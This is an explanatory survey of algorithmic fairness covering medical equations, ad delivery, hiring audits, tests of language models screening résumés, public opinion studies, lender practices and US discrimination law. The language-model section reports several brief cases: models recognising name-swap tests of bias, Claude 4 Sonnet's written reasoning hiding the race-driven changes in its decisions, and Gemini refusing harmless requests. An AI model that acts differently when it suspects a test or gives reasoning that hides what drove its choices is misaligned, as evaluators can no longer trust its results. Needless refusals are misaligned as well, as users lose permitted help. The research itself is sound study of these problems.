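Researchers disagree about whether the new estimates are better. *When equations disagree* reports that the new equation is more accurate for Black Americans but tends to overestimate other patients' kidney function. In its cohort, up to 29 per cent of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease, which could delay their treatment. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that a given estimate used to correspond to about the same measured function in Black and other patients, and no longer does. This objection concerns calibration within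 groups and contradicts Obayemi and colleagues' view that the old equation gave Black patients falsely high estimates. A test for another substance in the blood, cystatin C, avoids the problem because the resulting estimates do not vary with race, but it is more expensive and less widely available.

From July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules, required hospitals to use race-neutral equations to estimate kidney function. This did not help people already on the waiting list, so from January 2023 hospitals also had to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and apply to have their waiting time restored. Eligibility for restored time therefore depended on race, although the new equations did not use it. The aim, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations*,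 was to give these candidates the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation.

HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports on a 2026 study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 people had gained waiting time under the policy, a median of 1.7 years, and the policy was associated with a higher transplant rate among Black candidates. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes around the same time may have contributed to the increase.

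At the Chicago transplant centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of the 274 potentially eligible Black patients gained waiting time. The centre could not find the old test results it needed for another 104, and the remaining 61 had left the list, received a transplant or died before it reviewed their cases. The need for old records is a particular problem for people who first learn that they have kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis, which Obayemi and colleagues note happens more often to ethnic minorities.

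### Advertising: who sees an offer

A gap can also arise because some people cost more to reach. In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published a study of an advert for careers in science and technology. The advertiser had not targeted either sex, but women were underrepresented among the people who saw it, as Galdón-Clavell (2026) notes in *Applied and Filtered*. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed this to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a system that tries to get the most views for its money will show the advert mainly to men. If it costs four cents to show the advert to a man and five cents to show it to a woman, $100 buys 2,500 views from men or 2,000 from women. Removing sex from the system's data would not remove the difference in price.

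The US Justice Department accused Meta of discrimination in how Facebook delivered housing adverts, and the two sides settled in June 2022. Chien and colleagues report that Meta had to stop using characteristics such as race and sex to target these adverts, develop a non-discriminatory alternative and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Its new system compares the people who have seen an advert with everyone in the audience the advertiser chose, then adjusts its bids to make the two groups more alike. This requires Meta to estimate the racial make-up of both groups, so the correction is group-aware even though advertisers can no longer target by race.

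### Hiring: what an audit covers

New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. The employer has to publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, but people often use the 80 per cent rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines.

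Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, which found that only 5 per cent of covered employers had posted an audit and that 96 per cent of the posted audits reported passing ratios. Employers with poor results have a reason not to post them, so the 96 per cent figure probably makes hiring tools in general look better than they are.

An audit of the tool alone can also miss much of what happens to applicants. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency between 2017 and 2022. Staff chose search terms, ran them through a commercial platform and drew up shortlists from the results. Outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable overall, but for mid-salary jobs women's shortlisting rate was 79 per cent of men's. The rate for non-binary candidates was under a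 third of men's, though the data included only 285 of them. People aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force, did not appear at all.

The agency could not say how much of this the platform caused, because the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. Staff kept no record of why they chose particular search terms or candidates. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

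### The people who act on a score

Doctors undid only a small part of the health-care algorithm's bias, although they decided whether to enrol many of the patients it referred to them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among people with similar scores would have produced a share of 18.3 per cent, and choosing the people with the worst predicted health at each score a share of 26.9 per cent.

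Human discretion can also add bias. Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations based on risk scores, and found that judges departed from the recommendations more harshly for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Even perfectly fair scores would not have prevented this, and an audit of the scores would not have detected it.

### Changing the target or changing the numbers

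The health-care researchers changed the outcome that the algorithm was trained to predict. Amsterdam kept its label, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, and reweighted its records to even out the results. Meta also adjusts results, by changing who sees an advert without changing what other advertisers pay. The kidney equation still has the same target but no longer uses race as an input. The transplant network went further and compensated people for past delays.

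The 84 per cent reduction in the health-care case came from existing data, and Amsterdam's correction had also looked successful at that stage, so we can't conclude that changing the target works and changing the numbers does not. Of these corrections, the kidney policy has the best evidence of benefit in use, though we know more about waiting times and transplants than about whether patients live longer.

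### People missing from the records

Records of a system in use are also incomplete in ways that a larger sample cannot fix. Amsterdam trained its model only on people it had already investigated. If caseworkers had tended to overlook errors by one group, those errors would be missing from the data, and the model would have predicted few errors for that group. Barcelona's agency did not record which candidates the platform filtered out or systematically track what happened to those it shortlisted, so nobody could tell whether the rejected candidates would have done the job better.

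A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses. It could approve a few of them at random and see who repays, though some of the loans would go bad. Amsterdam could have investigated a random sample of the applicants whom neither its caseworkers nor its model had flagged. But most of them would have done nothing wrong, and the city had built the model to avoid investigating such people.

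## Experiments on bias in language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. An employer with no hiring records of its own can use one to judge résumés, but nobody can calculate error rates without recorded outcomes. Researchers therefore test these models the way Bertrand and Mullainathan tested human employers. They submit the same application many times, changing only the name, and check whether the answers change.

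In one such test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, screened 24,024 pairs of job applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was distinctively white on one and distinctively Black on the other. In most pairs, both applications got the same answer. In 953 pairs only the white-named candidate got a phone interview, and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did. That difference of 510 pairs means the interview rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white-named candidates.

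### Scores by race and sex

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), An, Huang and colleagues used a variant of this method. They generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and drew each candidate's experience, education, skills and name at random. With so many résumés, the groups are equally qualified on average. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The second column of results shows what would happen if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of candidates.

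| Compared with white men | Average score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

An audit by race alone would have missed most of this, because the high scores of Black women largely offset the low scores of Black men. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points lower than white candidates. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that four other models also favoured women, and that most of the five models gave Black men lower scores than white men.

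### Newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test of GPT-3.5 described above and repeated it on 13 later models. The table shows results for seven of the 14 models. A positive number means the model favoured white candidates or men.

| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
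| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the later models significantly favoured white candidates or men. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias first overshot and then moved models towards neutrality. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also suspect that such efforts made the models they tested slightly favour women and non-white candidates. But the evidence for a move towards neutrality comes mainly from OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black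 candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even smaller gaps in five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants for jobs, loans and emergency medical care, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a negligible difference. In the rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference.

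The study could have missed small effects, however. In hiring, it was sensitive enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one earlier research had reported for charitable aid, but it could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or medicine.

When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models always ranked them equally. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers could not tell whether the models ranked the applications equally because they recognised the test or because the applications were otherwise identical. They therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which made the comparison less obvious.

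### Why the studies disagree

Differences between old and new models only partly explain the conflicting results. The same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured women when An and colleagues had it score candidates, but men when Gao and colleagues had it choose whom to interview.

Tests of pay can give a different result from tests of hiring. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them a few years old, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. All five gave estimates 1 to 3 per cent higher for men. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test.

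But Keita and colleagues changed the wording as well as the name, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the models played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they played a senior expert.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested models that convert text into numbers so that a search system can match résumés to jobs. According to the University of Washington, these models favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names 11 per cent of the time.

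Finally, a model may favour or disfavour a particular name. *Fragile preferences* reports that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64 per cent of direct comparisons, although the researchers had picked names that would not signal different races. In a test with only a few names, a quirk like this could look like a racial preference.

### Adding realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can pass a simple bias test but fail a more realistic one. All their prompts told the model not to discriminate. With little else in the prompt, four models that anyone can download had racial gaps in interview rates of at most about two percentage points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details,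 Mistral Small's gap rose from two points to 11.

Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates and women. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of six to nine points when given Meta's details. Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but deleting it made little difference, so the cause is still unclear.

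Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried a correction inside the model, which represents text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race. They then set every résumé's value along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. If texts about white people averaged 4 and texts about Black people averaged 2, every résumé's value would be set to 3. They did the same for sex.

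This correction is group-aware, because building it requires texts labelled by race and sex, but an employer can apply it without knowing a new applicant's group. It reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below one point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Howard, a historically Black university. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

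The correction requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer that uses a closed model such as GPT-4o cannot apply it. The tests covered only two races and two sexes, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

### From a test to real hiring

If only the name in a prompt changes, and the model's answers change by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. This conclusion applies only to the model, task and prompt tested. The difference may not be due to race alone, because names also suggest education, income and citizenship.

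A test that changes only the name also misses proxies. A model that marks down anyone with a career gap will pass, even if it rejects more women because more women have taken time off to raise children. The test is therefore better at detecting something like disparate treatment than disparate impact.

The effect on hiring also depends on what people do with the model's advice. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 participants chose between job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Their choices showed little racial bias without the recommendations, but mirrored the system's bias when they received them. This suggests that human review may not remove a model's bias, though the participants were not filling real jobs.

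Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that discrimination is easier to prove against an algorithm than against a manager, because anyone with access can rerun the algorithm under controlled conditions. They acknowledge that rejected applicants rarely have that access. Karvonen and Marks found that a small change to the prompt can create or remove a gap between groups, so an applicant would need access to the employer's own prompt as well as the model to run the test.

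### Ignoring groups or noticing differences

All these tests score models as if the right answer were the same for every group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that it often isn't. For example, if a clothing store bans headwear, US law may require it to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. They classify 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models as rewarding models that treat every group the same.

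Researchers built eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Half the questions in each benchmark call for distinguishing between groups and half do not. Four benchmarks concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four concern values, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful.

Each model gets two scores. "Difference awareness" is how often the model picks the right group when a question calls for a distinction. "Contextual awareness" is the share of the distinctions it makes that are correct. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and 1,000 that don't. If a model picks the right group on 600 of the first set and the wrong group on none, and singles out a group on 200 of the second set, its difference awareness is 60 per cent and its contextual awareness is 600 out of 800, or 75 per cent.

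Two models that scored at least 95 per cent on established fairness tests rarely scored above 75 per cent on tests of difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups when appropriate. Researchers then added common debiasing instructions, such as a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, to three large models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made models distinguish between groups when they should not.

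The wrong answers about occupations are clear evidence of harm, because the facts do not depend on anyone's idea of fairness. But the instructions had much larger effects on the questions about values. One of these is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white management analysts, and the answer scored as correct is "Black Americans". Someone who opposes affirmative action could see a lower score on such questions as an improvement. Wang and colleagues let users choose the benchmarks whose values they share, and advise against averaging all eight.

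### The Gemini images

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images of people. According to Gizmodo (2024), it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and appeared to refuse to show white people. Google disabled the feature about three weeks after launch.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, apologised in a blog post (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*) and gave two causes in a passage that BW Businessworld quotes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

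The first cause was applying a correction where it did not fit. Showing a range of people makes sense when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, but a picture of German soldiers in 1943 should reflect who they were. Wang and colleagues cite the episode as an example of the failure they set out to measure.

### The US government's definition

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that can distort what AI systems produce. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* summarises as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological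 judgments into a model's answers. The order does not govern which models private employers use.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the principles in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (11 December 2025). GovExec (2025) reports that OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and also told them to modify existing contracts. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages compliance. According to CDO Magazine, vendors can use documents such as training summaries and test scores to show compliance, and agencies should not ask for a model's weights. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

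Both the order's truth-seeking principle and Wang and colleagues' tests treat misstating history or employment figures as a failure. But the government and its critics disagree about what neutrality requires. Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring group differences is itself a choice of values, because it can leave the effects of past discrimination in place. The order treats efforts to promote diversity as an ideology that developers should keep out of their models.

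The question about management analysts shows why neutrality is hard to define. The possible answers are more effort for Black Americans, more effort for white Americans, or no additional effort for either, and each expresses a view about what society should do. A model could avoid taking sides by describing the dispute, but Wang and colleagues discard responses that do not choose an answer.

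## Surveys of the public and interviews with practitioners

Because the choice between fairness measures depends partly on values, some researchers have asked the public which measures they prefer. Others have interviewed people who have to choose a measure at work. American lenders are especially useful to interview because they have been testing their models for discrimination for decades.

### Which measure people choose

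In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Half judged predictions of crime and half judged predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed the race and sex of ten imaginary people, what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted about them, and what actually happened. Participants picked the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory. Each person answered at most 20 questions, and the researchers then worked out which of four fairness criteria best matched that person's answers.

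Equal selection rates matched the answers of 80 per cent of participants in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario, and no other criterion matched more than 4 per cent. The researchers had expected people to care about equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers, but only about a fifth of the participants were conservative, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

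Equal selection rates may have done well because they are the easiest to check by eye, since participants can ignore the actual outcomes. To test this, the researchers calculated the gaps for another 20 people in each scenario. Equal selection rates still matched 17 of the 20 for crime, but only nine of the 20 for cancer.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, got a different result by describing the trade-off openly. They showed 502 people two models for deciding who gets bail. Each model equalised one property between Black and white defendants and left another unequal. A false positive was someone denied bail who would have turned up for trial. In one pair, the first model had a false positive rate of 35 per cent for both groups, but its accuracy was 79 per cent for one group and 53 per cent for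 the other. The second was 61 per cent accurate for both groups, but its false positive rates were 45 and 24 per cent.

When participants chose between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy, more than half preferred equal false positive rates and fewer than a fifth preferred equal accuracy. Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to equal bail rates, by 47 to 16 per cent, when the unequal figures disadvantaged white defendants, but showed no such preference when they disadvantaged Black defendants. In nine of the 12 versions of the experiment, participants showed no significant preference, and at least 24 per cent favoured each option.

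The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Srivastava and colleagues did not include equal false positive rates among their four main criteria. When they replaced equal selection rates with other criteria, they could not confidently match most participants with any of them.

Later studies have not found a consistent favourite either. In a credit scenario, participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a definition of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) estimated how much weight people gave to three kinds of criteria when judging a surgical model. For race, they gave a weight of 0.44 to criteria related to error rates, 0.42 to those related to calibration and 0.14 to equal selection. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted people's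 preferences about a job-matching system into five clusters, only one of which tended to prioritise equal selection rates.

### How the question changes the answer

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether moral guidance affects which fairness criterion people choose. In a Zurich laboratory, 109 people with a background in science or technology considered an agency that gives job coaching to Black and white job seekers. About half chose one of four fairness criteria directly. The others decided who benefits from coaching and whether only people who would find a job afterward deserve it, and their answers determined their criterion.

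Equal opportunity compares the share of suitable people in each group who get a place. Seventeen of 54 people chose it without guidance, and 31 of 55 chose it with guidance. But three of the six combinations of answers led to equal opportunity, so random answers would have produced it about half the time. The questionnaire's structure may explain the change better than moral reflection does.

In an online study of 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of chart significantly changed how fair a model seemed (*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*).

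### Accuracy and the stakes

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between accuracy and equality. One algorithm was right 94 per cent of the time overall, but 99 per cent for men and 89 per cent for women. Another was right 86 per cent of the time for both sexes, and a third was in between. People gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted how bad someone's flu would be, and more for decisions about jail time than for setting bail. The equal algorithm was less accurate for women as well as for men. People who rejected it may have been objecting to making both groups worse off for the sake of equality, and might have accepted a loss of accuracy that helped someone.

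*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 Americans in 2025 about whether it was acceptable for people or for automated systems to make four kinds of decision. It then offered some participants four systems, ranging from an accurate one with a strong bias to a very inaccurate one with none. The last column of the table combines the two more accurate options.

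| Decision | Human decision acceptable | Automated decision acceptable | Chose accuracy over less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 80% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% | 78% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% | 68% |

This result may not show that people generally put accuracy ahead of equality, because the bias in question was a preference for brunettes, and people might answer differently about race. The only unbiased system also gave "highly incorrect" results, which few people would want from a court or an insurer, whatever they thought about equality.

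In eight of the 12 versions of Harrison and colleagues' study, most participants also preferred a human judge to either model. Many said that a judge could consider each case individually.

### Whether a correction may use race

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants. The loan officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or split it in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. If the rates were 70 and 40 per cent, the proportional split would be about $31,800 and $18,200.

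The first 200 participants knew only the applicants' repayment rates, and generally rated the proportional split as fairest. So did another 1,800, who also knew that one applicant was Black and the other white. When one applicant was far more likely to repay, this second group considered it fairer to give that person all the money than to split it equally, but only if that person was Black. The researchers see this as some support for affirmative action. The popularity of the proportional split is harder to interpret, because it is also the obvious compromise, and a lender that must approve or refuse each applicant cannot use it.

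*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,193 Americans' views on favouring disadvantaged groups. Participants read about an algorithm that recommended people for job interviews or for release on bail. One version was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups than other people with similar qualifications or criminal records. Other versions favoured historically privileged groups or treated every group alike.

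Participants rated equal treatment best for both job interviews and bail decisions. They preferred favouring marginalised groups to favouring privileged ones in job interviews, but rated the two about equally badly in bail decisions. Liberals were more supportive than conservatives of favouring marginalised groups in hiring, and non-white participants were more supportive than white participants of doing so in bail decisions. Some participants first read about past and continuing discrimination, but this made no significant difference to their ratings. Participants also disagreed about who is marginalised, which may explain part of the political divide.

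These answers concern favouring one of two similar people, so they are not evidence of what the public thinks about using race to fix a model that makes more mistakes about one group. Public opinion probably depends on the purpose of using race. Harrison and colleagues cite an earlier study in which support for considering race rose from 17 to 42 per cent when participants learned that it would make predictions more accurate. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and their own experience of bail decisions also influenced which inputs they considered fair.

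### What public opinion can support

Most of these participants were Americans doing paid online tasks. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) notes that earlier studies mostly covered a single country and at most a few hundred people, too few to show reliably how nationality or other personal traits affect the choice of measure. The Zurich experiment does not show these effects reliably either, because its participants differed from the Americans in age and education as well as country, and considered a different problem.

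Surveys with better samples would still not show which measure is fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such research implicitly treats people as good judges of fairness and their opinions as a "ground truth" for testing mathematical definitions. Surveys are better evidence of what people will accept, which matters to a government that needs public consent. On present evidence, any choice of measure would leave a substantial minority dissatisfied.

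### How American lenders test their models

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how financial firms look for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for this work. The team usually begins by rating how much risk a model poses. Models that approve loans or set prices get the closest attention.

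Reviewers then remove protected characteristics from the inputs, ask whether each remaining input has a sensible connection with creditworthiness, and test whether it is closely correlated with a protected characteristic. Some firms keep colour-coded lists in which red inputs are forbidden, yellow ones need more study and green ones are safe to use.

For the riskiest models, the team also measures gaps between groups, for example by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely have records of customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The CFPB had indicated that this was acceptable. Black and colleagues think this gives firms a reason not to ask borrowers about their race, even though self-reported data would be more reliable. Lenders have no comparable way to estimate most other characteristics, such as disability, and one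 engineer said firms mainly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

Firms disagree about what counts as a problem. One firm compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considers a model low-risk if it does not widen the historical gap between groups. This test resembles Eva's base rate tracking, so a calibrated score would pass it even if approval rates differed greatly between groups.

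### Searching for a better model

If the team finds a gap, it usually looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model to see whether the gap shrinks. This method works better for a simple model with a few distinct inputs than for a complex one, where other inputs can act as proxies for the one removed. One participant who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer said the method "doesn't work anymore".

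A few firms search more widely. They build thousands of models with different inputs and settings, then choose the one with the smallest gap between groups among those whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the required level. Other firms accept no loss of performance. One vendor complained that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that a firm may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 per cent over time before retraining it, yet reject a similar loss when it would reduce the gap.

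Executives make the final decision and can overrule the fair lending team if they think an alternative costs too much. A lawyer at one bank did not believe regulators expected the bank to make unprofitable decisions.

### The wall around race data

Many lenders separate the staff who build a model from the staff who test it for discrimination, and let only the testers see data on race. Lenders do this because they fear that using such data to build a model would be disparate treatment, even to reduce a racial gap. Keeping the data from the builders also ensures that nobody puts race into the model.

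Staff said that separating the people who test models from the people who build them makes correction slower and less effective. At some firms, the builders may not see the test results. One engineer said the testers would tell the builders to change a model without saying what was wrong with it. The builders then had to guess, send back a new version and wait for the testers to assess it. Another engineer left a company partly because the testers were so reluctant to talk to the builders.

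Some lenders are relaxing the separation between model builders and bias testing. At a few, the builders finish the most accurate model they can and only then test it themselves for gaps between groups. Another firm gives its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer demographic information from the results.

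### Examinations and lawsuits

Interviewees said regular examinations by regulators drove this work more than lawsuits did. Financial regulators can send examiners into a lender without waiting for a complaint, and can order it to fix any problems they find. One lawyer's firm searched for alternatives and documented the searches mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law acts almost entirely on complaints, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know how the employer's software works is unlikely to file one.

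Regulators never specified which tests to use or how much model performance a lender should give up, so examinations did not guarantee a thorough search. Some firms used this freedom to try newer methods, while others did as little as possible. One bank often skipped statistical testing of models that used ordinary credit data, because it expected it could justify them as common practice. Another participant said that many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search to show the regulator.

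The interviews took place before the CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact, so they describe a supervisory system that has since changed. If lenders were acting mainly because of examinations, they may now be doing less, but nobody has repeated the interviews.

Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals, and did not interview anyone from a smaller lender or a state regulator. People who agree to discuss fair lending may work at firms that take it unusually seriously, and may describe their own work favourably. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these practices exist, but weak evidence of how common they are across the industry.

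Surveys and interviews also don't show what the law requires. Examiners may tolerate a practice that a court would reject, or a bank's lawyers may forbid a lawful one. Black and colleagues suspect that lenders overestimate the legal risk of using race data to correct a model, but their interviews show only that lenders act on their fear of that risk.

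## United States law on what counts as discrimination

A bank's lawyers must decide what counts as discrimination even though philosophers disagree about fairness. They look up which law covers a decision, how courts have interpreted it, and what regulators will enforce. The answer applies to one country at one time, and it can change when Congress amends a statute, judges reinterpret it, or a new president stops enforcing it. American law on disparate impact has changed in all three ways since 1971.

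### From Griggs to the three-step test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its original text did not mention disparate impact, which the Supreme Court read into it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required employees to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it thought Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices and not just the motives behind them.

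The finding that Duke Power had no bad intentions was doubtful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would sharply limit the doctrine, cites historical accounts that the company rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. *Griggs* can therefore be read as holding the company liable either for harm it did not intend or for discrimination it intended but concealed.

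In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that an imbalance was not enough, and that plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also made plaintiffs prove that the practice had no business justification. Congress reversed this second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and set out three steps:

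1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would serve its needs with a smaller gap.

This partly answers the dispute over fairness measures. The first step usually compares selection rates, so a case can start even if base rates differ. But that difference can help the employer at the second step, because a practice that accurately identifies people who will do the job well may be lawful despite the gap in selection rates.

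### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These guidelines are the source of the 80 per cent rule of thumb for employment, also called the four-fifths rule. An employer whose screening model selected the same shares as the lender would have a ratio of 44/56, or 0.786, just below the 0.8 threshold.

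The four-fifths rule does not govern loans, and failing it does not prove discrimination. If an employer selected 14 of only 25 applicants from one group and 11 of 25 from another, the ratio of the selection rates would be 0.79, just below the threshold of 0.8, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A 12-point gap passes if the rates are 90 and 78 per cent (a ratio of 0.87) but fails if they are 20 and 8 per cent (0.4). The Guidelines partly address these problems by letting agencies also consider statistical significance and sample size.

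### Applying the steps to an algorithm

Suppose the employer's model screens 1,000 applicants from each group and gets the same results as the lender's, with good job performance in place of loan repayment. At the first step, a plaintiff can point to the 12-point gap and the model that caused it. At the second, the employer can reply that 80 per cent of the applicants its model selects do the job well, compared with 20 per cent of those it rejects.

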